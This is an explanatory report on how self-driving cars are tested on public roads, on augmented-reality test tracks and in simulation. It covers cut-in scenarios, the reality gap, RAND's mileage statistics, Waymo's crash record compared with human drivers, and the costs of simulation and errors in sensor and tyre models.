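# Road tests, augmented-reality test tracks and simulation for self-driving cars: what each costs and how far its results can be trusted

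## The three testing routes and what makes a result credible

Testing a self-driving car means finding out how it behaves in traffic when no human supervises it, and whether that behaviour is safe enough for public use. Developers have three main routes. They can drive the car on public roads, drive it on a closed track while feeding it data about virtual traffic, or run its driving software against computer models of the car, the road and everyone on it. Regulators expect developers to use a mix of methods. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a guide from the French transport administration, describes a United Nations working group's method, which combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions.

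### The driving system, its domain and the scenario

Developers test the automated driving system, or ADS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

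An ADS usually works as a chain of modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes four. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw signals. Perception uses these signals to identify lanes and objects and to locate the car. Planning predicts where other road users are going and picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. Some newer systems replace the last three modules with a single learned network. A fault in any module can cause a crash, so it matters which modules a test exercises.

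An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed to work in. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a typical ODD for the system they tested, which covers American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. A pass under those conditions is no evidence of how the system would perform on a motorway at night.

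Within the ODD, testers work with scenarios, which are described traffic situations whose speeds and distances they can vary. In a cut-in, for example, a car in the next lane moves into the test car's lane a short distance ahead of it. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2018) describes a cut-in with three numbers, written together as x: the speed of the car that cuts in, the gap between the two cars, and the closing speed. The result of each run is g(x), the smallest gap during the manoeuvre, and g(x) ≤ 0 means a crash. Some cut-ins are more common than others, so x has a probability distribution, f(x). The crash probability for the scenario is the probability that an x drawn from f(x) gives g(x) ≤ 0. The paper's test grid had 2,560 combinations, with the other car's speed ranging from 5 to 35 metres per second, the closing speed from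 0 to 30 metres per second and the gap from 1 to 10 metres.

The boundary between a near miss and a collision can be sharp. Suppose the test car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at a steady 20 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is one second. To avoid a collision, the test car must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes, which takes constant braking of at least 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at 6 m/s², braking immediately leaves a smallest gap of about 1.7 metres. If braking starts 0.3 seconds later, the cars collide.

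Testers pick the variables they can control. Liu and colleagues treated the car as a black box whose speed they could not set, so they varied only the relative speed and the gap. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of real driving and graded each combination of speed and gap by how much braking it would demand compared with what human drivers do. They took 36 test cases from the low-, medium- and high-risk bands, leaving out trivial cases and those beyond observed human ability. The EU rules also require tests of cut-ins in which a collision is unavoidable.

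### The same cut-in on each route

On a public road, the test car has to drive until another driver cuts in, at whatever speed and gap that driver chooses. Everything about the event is real, including the danger. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that on-road testing exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

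In augmented-reality (AR) track testing, the real car drives at 30 m/s on a closed track, and a computer places a virtual car 10 metres in front of it. The computer may send the driving software a message that an object is there, or insert the object into the sensor signals. The real tyres and brakes then have to stop the car. If they fail, the car passes through the virtual one without a collision, and the crew can repeat the test with the same gap and closing speed.

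In simulation no real vehicle moves, and simulators differ widely. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested cut-ins in two of them. The detailed simulator, CARLA, generated lidar signals for the driving software to interpret and modelled the car as a solid body subject to forces. The simple one gave the software the exact position of every obstacle and calculated the car's motion with a "bicycle model", which represents the car geometrically with one front and one rear wheel. A test took about 28 seconds in CARLA and 15 in the simple simulator.

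Lambertenghi and colleagues break a test set-up into six components and ask of each whether it is real or simulated. Applied to the three routes in their plainest form, the breakdown looks like this:

| Component | On-road testing | AR track testing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | Real | Real track and real weather | Virtual |
| Other road users | Real | Virtual, sometimes with physical dummies | Virtual |
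| Perception | Real sensors, real objects | Mixed or virtual: virtual objects reach the software as data or as altered sensor signals | Virtual sensor signals, or exact positions with no sensing at all |
| Localization (the car's own position) | Real | Real | Virtual |
| Actuation (steering, brakes, vehicle motion) | Real | Real | Virtual |
| Computer and control software | Real | Real | Usually the real software, on an ordinary computer or on the car's own |

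The platforms in the middle column vary the most. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two that put a real car among virtual traffic. AD-VILS keeps the physical car, its localization and its control computer but simulates what the car perceives. Sim-on-Wheels keeps the real sensors as well. A lidar fault that would delay braking in the cut-in could go unnoticed on AD-VILS but might show up on Sim-on-Wheels.

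### In-the-loop tests, closed and open

Some tests fall between pure simulation and the open road because they connect something real to a simulated world. Engineers name these tests after the real part. A software-in-the-loop test runs the real driving code on a general-purpose computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses a physical component, such as the brake control unit, with its final software and simulated input and output signals. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses the whole car, either on a test bed or on a track, and AR track testing is the track version.

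The steps differ in whether they can catch the 0.3-second delay in the example. If the delay comes from the car's own computer, a software-in-the-loop test on a faster desktop machine can miss it, while a hardware-in-the-loop test with that computer connected can catch it. If it comes from the brakes, the tester needs real brakes or a model that includes the lag. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the label alone doesn't show which parts are real. A report of a "vehicle-in-the-loop" result therefore needs to list the real and simulated components.

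A second distinction, between closed-loop and open-loop tests, applies to all of these. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. If it brakes, the gap stops shrinking and the following sensor readings show that. In an open-loop test, the car's actions have no effect on what follows. For example, if a developer replays a recording of a real cut-in to new software, the software may order hard braking, but the recording continues with the gap that the original driver left. The test can show whether the software detected the other car and when it commanded braking, but it cannot show g(x), because the smallest gap in the recording resulted from the original driver's actions.

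Definitions differ on how much has to react before a loop counts as closed. Lambertenghi and colleagues require only that the system's actions affect the car's motion and its later observations. The European Commission's definition also requires the simulated objects to respond. In Liu and colleagues' cut-in cases, the other car changes lane at constant speed along a fixed curve, whatever the test car does, so these cases meet the first definition but arguably not the second. A human driver who saw the test car getting close in the mirror might speed up or swerve back.

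### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. The two tests can differ in how a camera image looks, how the other driver behaves, how the tyres grip or how long a signal takes to arrive. A car may therefore pass the simulated test and fail the real one, or the reverse.

False confidence arises when the simulator misses a failure that would happen on the road. In a simulator that leaves out the 0.3-second delay, the test car stops closing on the other car with 1.7 metres to spare, but on the road it crashes. A false alarm is the opposite error, a simulated failure that would not happen in reality. If the tyre model allows only 4 m/s² of braking on the wet road, the simulated car needs 12.5 metres and hits the other car, whereas the real car, with 6 m/s² and prompt brakes, stays clear. Engineers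 may then spend weeks repairing software that was not at fault. False confidence is usually the worse error, because the car goes onto the road with the problem unfixed.

A large gap between simulation and reality can matter less than a small one. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the subject, note that a better-looking image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing difference near a braking threshold can change a test's result. The same test can also end differently on two runs, which is one reason Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure. A single mismatch between a simulated run and a real one may therefore be due to chance.

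Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in experiment illustrates how much the choice of simulator can matter. They counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below half a second, and ran a search algorithm to find failures six times in each of two simulators, for two and a half hours per run. The search in the simple simulator tried about 610 cut-ins per run and produced no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. The search in the detailed simulator tried about 320 and found about 129 failures per run. The experiment compares only the two simulators, so it doesn't show how closely either matches real driving.

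### Fidelity and credibility

Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen features of the real thing. Credibility is how well a result justifies a particular claim, so a more detailed simulator does not necessarily give more credible results. The European Commission's rules list five properties to examine in a simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Of these five, accuracy is the closest to fidelity.

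Suppose the simple simulator, which gives the planner the other car's exact position, shows the ADS starting to brake too late in the cut-in. This is good evidence of a planning fault, as long as the motion model is adequate at that speed. A pass in the same simulator is no evidence that the ADS can detect the other car in rain, because the test included neither rain nor perception. The same fidelity is enough for the first claim but not for the second. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), a paper on simulators that learn to generate their virtual world from data, states the general principle that certification requires sufficient fidelity for a declared use, not maximum realism.

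Physical tests need the same scrutiny. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the routes for testing perception in rain. Real roads give the truest conditions, but testers can't choose how hard it rains. Simulation lets them choose, but it still struggles to reproduce what bad weather does to sensors and road surfaces. Test sites therefore spray water over real sensors, though the spray only imitates rain. At the CARISSMA site in Germany, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced a measured average of about 31. In another experiment the paper cites, lidar returns from a target fell as the artificial rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, apparently because the nozzles had been changed and made different drops. A result labelled "passed at 50 mm/h" would therefore show how the sensors performed in the spray,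 but would be doubtful evidence of how they would perform in natural rain of that intensity.

How testers choose their cases also limits what a result can show. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the open-source ADS Autoware.Universe completed all 36 cut-in cases without a collision. In Sorokin and colleagues' detailed simulator, a related system, Autoware Mini, failed about 40% of the cut-ins. These results are compatible because the software differs, and near misses count as failures in one study while only collisions do in the other. Liu and colleagues also spread their cases across graded levels of risk, while Sorokin and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly generated new cases from the ones that went worst. The first result supports a claim about basic competence and the second a claim that dangerous cases exist, but neither is an estimate of how often such a car would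 crash in ordinary traffic.

### The usual ranking

Most discussions nonetheless start from the same ranking of credibility, which Huang and colleagues set out in 2018, shortly after a self-driving Uber car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They wrote that on-road tests are the most credible but are expensive and risky. AR track tests are less risky, but they may overlook factors present in natural driving and are still fairly slow and costly. Simulation is cheap and quick but less credible than either. Their reasoning follows the component table: the road is the "true" test, the AR track keeps the physical car, and simulation drops that too. They ranked old results from earlier software versions or similar cars below all three.

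They needed an order because their statistical method, co-Kriging, uses results from the higher routes to correct results from the lower ones. They called the ranking arbitrary and said the method would still run with a wrong one, though less accurately. The ranking is a reasonable default, but it applies to whole routes, and credibility depends on the claim being tested. A thousand dry, uneventful miles on a real motorway may reveal less about how a car handles a hard cut-in on a wet road than one well-instrumented afternoon at a track. The following sections test the ranking against road records, simulator studies, track experiments and direct comparisons between the routes.

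## Public-road driving: how many miles are needed and what the record shows

The main difficulty with on-road testing is the distance required, because serious crashes are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. A small test fleet could therefore go years without a death even if it drove worse than people do.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the distance in *Driving to safety*. They started with the easiest case, a fleet that has no deaths at all. Let λ be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume it is the same for every mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − λ)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is tiny. If a fleet with death rate λ would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record,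 testers can claim with 95% confidence that their own fleet's rate is below λ. Writing C for the confidence and setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that its event rate is below a given limit, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between events at that limit without having one, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

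Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, or about two months of driving for the same hundred cars. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, gave a German example in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). If human drivers average 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, a test fleet must cover 11.6 million kilometres without a collision.

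The required mileage also depends on how confident the testers want to be. For deaths, 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, requires 64 million miles, and 99% requires about 420 million. A single death during the test raises the requirement at 95% confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

All this driving would show only that the fleet is no more dangerous than the average human driver. To show that it is safer by some margin, testers need enough deaths, or enough miles without them, to tell two similar rates apart. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance is

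n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 11 billion miles and 518 years. Kalra and Paddock round this to 500 years in their summary of the results:

| Event, with human rate per 100 million miles | No events, 95% confidence | Rate known to within 20% | Proof of a 20% improvement, 80% power |
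|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Later writers sometimes mix up these figures. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) pairs the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement with the 400 years needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles and 225 years for showing a 20% improvement, but a test of that length would miss a real improvement of that size half the time.

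The required mileage falls quickly as the car gets better, because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to prove. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 92% chance of passing after 435 million miles, since it would probably have had one death or none. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* made this point in reply to the RAND work, but added that the first self-driving cars would not be ten times better than people.

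Kalra and Paddock considered even their own estimates optimistic because they treated the human rate as known and fixed. Many crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would be involved in about 99 deaths over the 11 billion miles needed to prove it, compared with about 124 for human drivers. Test miles that replaced human journeys would therefore save lives, but miles driven only for testing would add deaths.

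### The driverless record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Waymo's public safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported that month that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

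Most of this evidence could be collected only because the cars were already in service. Kalra and Paddock had argued that developers could not drive enough miles to prove safety before release, and the Waymo record doesn't contradict that. Waymo uses the record as a check after release. Before it releases a new version, it relies on a "safety case", a structured argument that draws on several kinds of test.

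Comparing this record with human driving takes more than dividing crashes by miles, because companies and people report crashes differently. The crash reports come from a 2021 order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Until 2025, the order required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. People leave about half of their crashes unreported. Waymo partly addresses this difference by focusing on outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. For crashes with any reported injury, it raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police.

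In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that insurers support. They excluded duplicate reports, crashes during manual driving or on private property, and incidents that were not really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of the remaining 736 cases. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish comparable mileage.

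A third comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes its results, which appear here with the other two:

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
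| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% | Statistically significant |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92% | Statistically significant |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| | | Crashes with an injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| | | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% | 77% to 85% |
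| | | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's published totals and treat the human benchmark as exact. For example, Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce so large a difference, even with so few crashes.

IIHS and Waymo found similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%. This is reassuring because they chose their cases and benchmarks differently, although the results are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. Despite the close match, their estimates for human drivers in San Francisco differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and did not correct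 for unreported crashes. Waymo did correct for them, and it gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, reasoning that denser districts have more crashes. Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on either benchmark, by 76% on the first and 90% on the second, but the size of the advantage in a single city depends heavily on such choices.

Some of the remaining objections have partial answers:

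- **Empty cars.** A driverless car often has nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes across all operators and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.
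- **Newer cars.** Waymo's vehicles are more modern than the average car on the road. Against drivers of recent models, the reductions in insurance claims were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.
- **Slower streets.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues left motorways out of both sides, but they had no mileage by speed limit and so could not adjust for this. It remains a real weakness.

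Waymo's figures also suggest which crashes its cars avoid best. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had an estimated 404. The improvement was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where the cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that the cars avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that they get hit from behind more often. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, although the second result fell just short of statistical significance.

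Jang's analysis, which needs no mileage data, extends the rear-end finding beyond Waymo. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, with a much wider margin of error. The method compares only the mix of crashes, so it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

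### Which severities the record can settle

On city streets in Waymo's established areas, the record is now enough to show that its cars have lower rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes than average human drivers and, with all its cities combined, a lower rate of serious-injury crashes. But average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that being safer than they are does not mean being as safe as a careful driver could be.

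It is not yet clear whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car from July 2021 through 2024, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

Waymo's later total of 271.3 million miles is not directly comparable with RAND's 275 million, which is based on deaths on all American roads. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets and found a human rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, a fleet would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore be enough only if there had been no more than one fatal crash.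 Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of the rarer types. They were in 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, and the difference could easily be chance. The company does not yet report separate results for motorways, and its current cities get little or no snow. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for an operator that keeps its mileage private.

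### Danger and cost

Public-road tests put many people at risk who never chose to ride in a self-driving car. In 2018, an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her and threw her into its path. The dragging probably injured her further. Teoh and colleagues write that the two cases were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. More recently, US accident investigators opened a case on a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

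Two cases are too few to show much about how often such crashes happen, and neither company's programme is a substitute for Waymo's much longer record. They do show that a fault that would take an afternoon's work to deal with in a simulator can injure or kill someone on the road and end the programme.

The financial cost is less well documented. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (Knauss, Schröder and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 26 testing specialists from industry and research, held in 2015 and 2016. It describes practical testing as expensive but gives no prices. Staff time is easier to estimate. At 25 mph, 275 million miles take 11 million hours of driving. With one safety operator in each car, working 2,000 hours a year, that is 5,500 years of paid work. Cars, sensor repairs and data analysis would add to the cost.

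Analyzing the crashes also takes time. At least two of the three IIHS researchers had to agree on how to classify each one, and they concluded that the method could not keep up with growing fleets. In Knauss and colleagues' interviews, carmakers said they used public-road driving mainly to collect data for simulations, rather than as a test in its own right. A few thousand miles can supply useful recordings for that purpose, even though they prove almost nothing about the death rate. The interviews are a decade old, however, and dealt largely with driver-assistance features.

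### What road driving cannot do

A particular scenario can take months to occur on a public road. Suppose a hard cut-in on wet asphalt happens every 50,000 miles. A car driving around the clock at 25 mph would meet about four a year. If the car handled one badly, the crew could not repeat it to check whether a software change had fixed the problem.

Burton, in the University of York piece, adds that engineers may be unable to reconstruct what state the system was in when it failed, and that, strictly speaking, every change to the driving function restarts the mileage count. As a partial remedy, he suggests counting near misses as well as collisions, since near misses are far more frequent. Using them to estimate a crash rate requires assumptions about how often a near miss turns into a crash, and those assumptions need support from other evidence.

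Results from one city don't necessarily carry over to another, because crash rates depend on the streets, speeds, weather and local drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. In their data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this came from two crashes in just over half a million miles. That is too few miles to judge whether Waymo is safe there, and would have been even with no crashes.

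In its first 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crash with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet that drove exactly as people do would have matched that record about 30% of the time. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there, still with no such crash, but the formula for a fleet without events gives a requirement of about 14 million miles, based on the human rate for such crashes in Atlanta. For less severe crashes, the first 5.4 million miles were enough to show a statistically significant difference, with injury crashes 86% below the human benchmark.

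Waymo's performance seems to vary less from city to city than human drivers' does, which is some reason to expect its results to hold elsewhere. Across the five areas, its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. But Waymo chose those cities, and results from five warm or mild places are weak evidence of how its cars would perform in Minneapolis in January. A developer expanding there would need further evidence, probably from tests on ice and snow, before it could rely on the Phoenix record.

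### The public as test subjects

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles make release partly an experiment, because crucial evidence arrives only afterwards. He considers the behaviour of these systems in real conditions too opaque for regulators to verify fully in a laboratory. The EU has responded by limiting where the cars may drive, testing their overall behaviour in scenarios, and relying more on road tests and monitoring after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an expanding experiment. Approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market.

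The main argument for testing on public roads is that some behaviour appears only in real traffic. Burton argues that planned tests can check a car's response to known hazards but are much less effective for hazards nobody has thought of. Real driving also reveals faults that arise when all the parts of the system work together. The San Francisco case, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the car's path, is a plausible example of an unforeseen hazard. Engineers could easily simulate it afterwards but would probably not have thought to include it in a test plan.

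Kalra and Paddock went further and recommended much of what troubles Eriksson. They expected uncertainty to remain at release whatever methods developers used, so they called for pilot projects and for rules that change as evidence comes in. The two sides largely agree on the facts, and Eriksson's strongest point is about who bears the risk. A passenger can decline to get into a driverless car, but a pedestrian crossing the street has no such choice. Even if developers need to learn from real traffic, there are still questions about how many cars should take part, which streets they should use and who should pay when someone is hurt. Kalra and Paddock proposed that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability for the pilot projects.

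## Computer simulation: its cost, its scale and where it departs from the road

A simulated crash injures nobody, and a developer can run thousands of cut-ins in a day instead of waiting months for one on the road. The results depend on simplified models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car.

### One simulated cut-in, step by step

In the earlier wet-road cut-in, the test car travels at 30 m/s, the other car is 10 metres ahead at 20 m/s, and braking is limited to 6 m/s². To simulate this, the tester first builds a scene with a map of the lanes, a road surface, weather and light, then places both cars in it. The simulator then moves time forward in small steps. Sorokin and colleagues used steps of 0.15 seconds in CARLA, the detailed simulator in their experiments.

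At each step, the simulator moves the other road users, either along a fixed path or according to a model of how people drive. It then generates the signals the test car's sensors would pick up, for example by drawing a camera image or calculating where lidar beams would land. The driving software processes these signals as it would on the road and sends steering and braking commands. A model of the vehicle turns the commands into motion, and the car's new position determines the sensor signals in the next step.

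Suppose the software needs one step to notice the other car. The gap shrinks from 10 metres to 8.5 before braking begins, and to about 7.1 after one step of full braking. The two speeds match after 1.7 seconds of braking, when 17 centimetres of the gap remain.

Finally, a program judges the run by a rule, which engineers call an oracle. The car passes if only a collision counts as a failure, but it fails under Sorokin and colleagues' half-second rule because the time to collision fell to about a quarter of a second. In tests with a pedestrian crossing the road, they counted a failure whenever the moving car came within a metre of the pedestrian.

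### Scale, speed and cost

General Motors (GM), which plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, has published several figures on its simulations. They come from Ali (2025), in *GM's path to full autonomy*, from Snyder (2026), in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*, and from GM's *Building the driver of the future*. All of them are company statements:

| Statement | Kind of simulation | Figure |
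|---|---|---|
| Ali, October 2025 | Detailed, closed loop | Millions of runs a day, or over 10,000 times an average American's daily driving time |
| Snyder, March 2026 | Detailed, closed loop | Millions of runs a day, or tens of thousands of days of human driving |
| GM, March 2026 | Not specified | About 100 years of human driving a day |
| Snyder, March 2026 | Stripped-down "Boxworld" | 50,000 times real time, or 1,000 km per second of processor time |

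A hundred years is about 36,500 days, which fits Snyder's "tens of thousands". If an average driver covers 30 miles in an hour of driving each day, GM simulates about 1.1 million miles a day, only about twice what Waymo's driverless cars cover on real streets. Spread over two million runs, the driving time is about a minute per run. The main advantage over road driving is therefore that GM can choose what happens in each minute. Ali says the company takes scenarios from its own driving data, national crash databases and academic research, then alters them. One example adds fog to a real encounter with a motorcyclist riding between lanes.

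Boxworld models only positions, speeds and the rules of the road, and GM uses it to train driving software rather than to test it. At the speed Snyder reports, one graphics processor would take about five days to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, while their hundred cars would take 12.5 years. Those simulated miles would prove nothing about the death rate, because Boxworld has no rain, potholes or sensor signals and so leaves out many of the causes of real crashes.

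Neither Ali nor Snyder gives a price, so computing time is the best guide to cost. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 27,000 tests in about 480 hours on one desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Their cut-in tests in CARLA took 28 seconds each, and at that rate the 2,560 combinations in Huang and colleagues' grid would take about 20 hours. A car that met four hard cut-ins a year on the road would need 640 years to meet 2,560.

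Longer or more detailed simulations take more computing time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so 2,560 of them would take one computer 23 days. In Sorokin and colleagues' motorway tests, a run took 320 seconds in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and 80 in a simple one. In *Can virtual testing meet robust validation requirements?* (Grant, 2024), Matt Daley, technical director of the simulation company rFpro, says that accurate simulations are often not simple, easy or fast to run. His company traces individual rays of light to reproduce shadows and reflections, which is too slow to run in real time. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can't easily use such images, because they include a real component that needs its input in real time.

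Staff and road data add to the cost of simulation. Daley's company created a job devoted to comparing its simulations with real measurements. Nora Harlammert, a consultant at the toolmaker dSpace, told Grant that developers also have to keep collecting data from test drives to check their models.

Using the detailed simulator only where it is likely to change the result saves money. Sorokin and colleagues ran a set of scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then trained a program to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two would agree. They ran each new scenario in the detailed simulator unless the program predicted agreement with high confidence. In the same time, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But it also missed some failures. When they took a sample of tests that had been run only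 in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed.

### Errors in sensor models

A simulated camera image differs from a real one in texture, light and lens effects. People may not notice, but a neural network may respond differently. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. One system, TCP, had been trained in CARLA, another simulator, and it failed consistently in the new ones until the researchers retrained it with data from all three. This shows that a network's driving can depend on the simulator it was trained in. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of each simulator's appearance from the effect of how its car moved, because the retraining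 data covered both.

A lidar model has to estimate how much light comes back from dark paint, wet asphalt or spray. If the model detects a pedestrian at 60 metres in rain but the real sensor does so only at 45, a car travelling at 15 m/s has one second less to react on the road than in the simulation. In Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian tests, a search of about 660 scenarios in the simple simulator, which skips sensing, found 17 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search of 360 scenarios in the detailed simulator, which included simulated lidar, found 76. Some of the difference may arise because the simple simulator also uses a simpler model of the car's motion.

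Researchers have paid less attention to radar than to cameras or lidar. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 56 dealt with camera perception, 23 with lidar and 10 with radar. Radar is hard to model because its waves bounce off barriers and other cars and can produce echoes of objects that aren't there.

Carmakers may also not know what a sensor model leaves out. Marc Pajon, who used to run testing technology at Renault, told Grant that sensor suppliers pare back their virtual models to protect trade secrets, which can make carmakers less confident in the results.

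### Errors in tyres, brakes and delays

Small errors in simulated tyre grip have large effects at high speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 75 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², but needs 90 metres at 5 m/s². If the simulator assumes the higher rate and the real tyres can only manage the lower one, the simulated car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian 80 metres away, whom the real car would hit.

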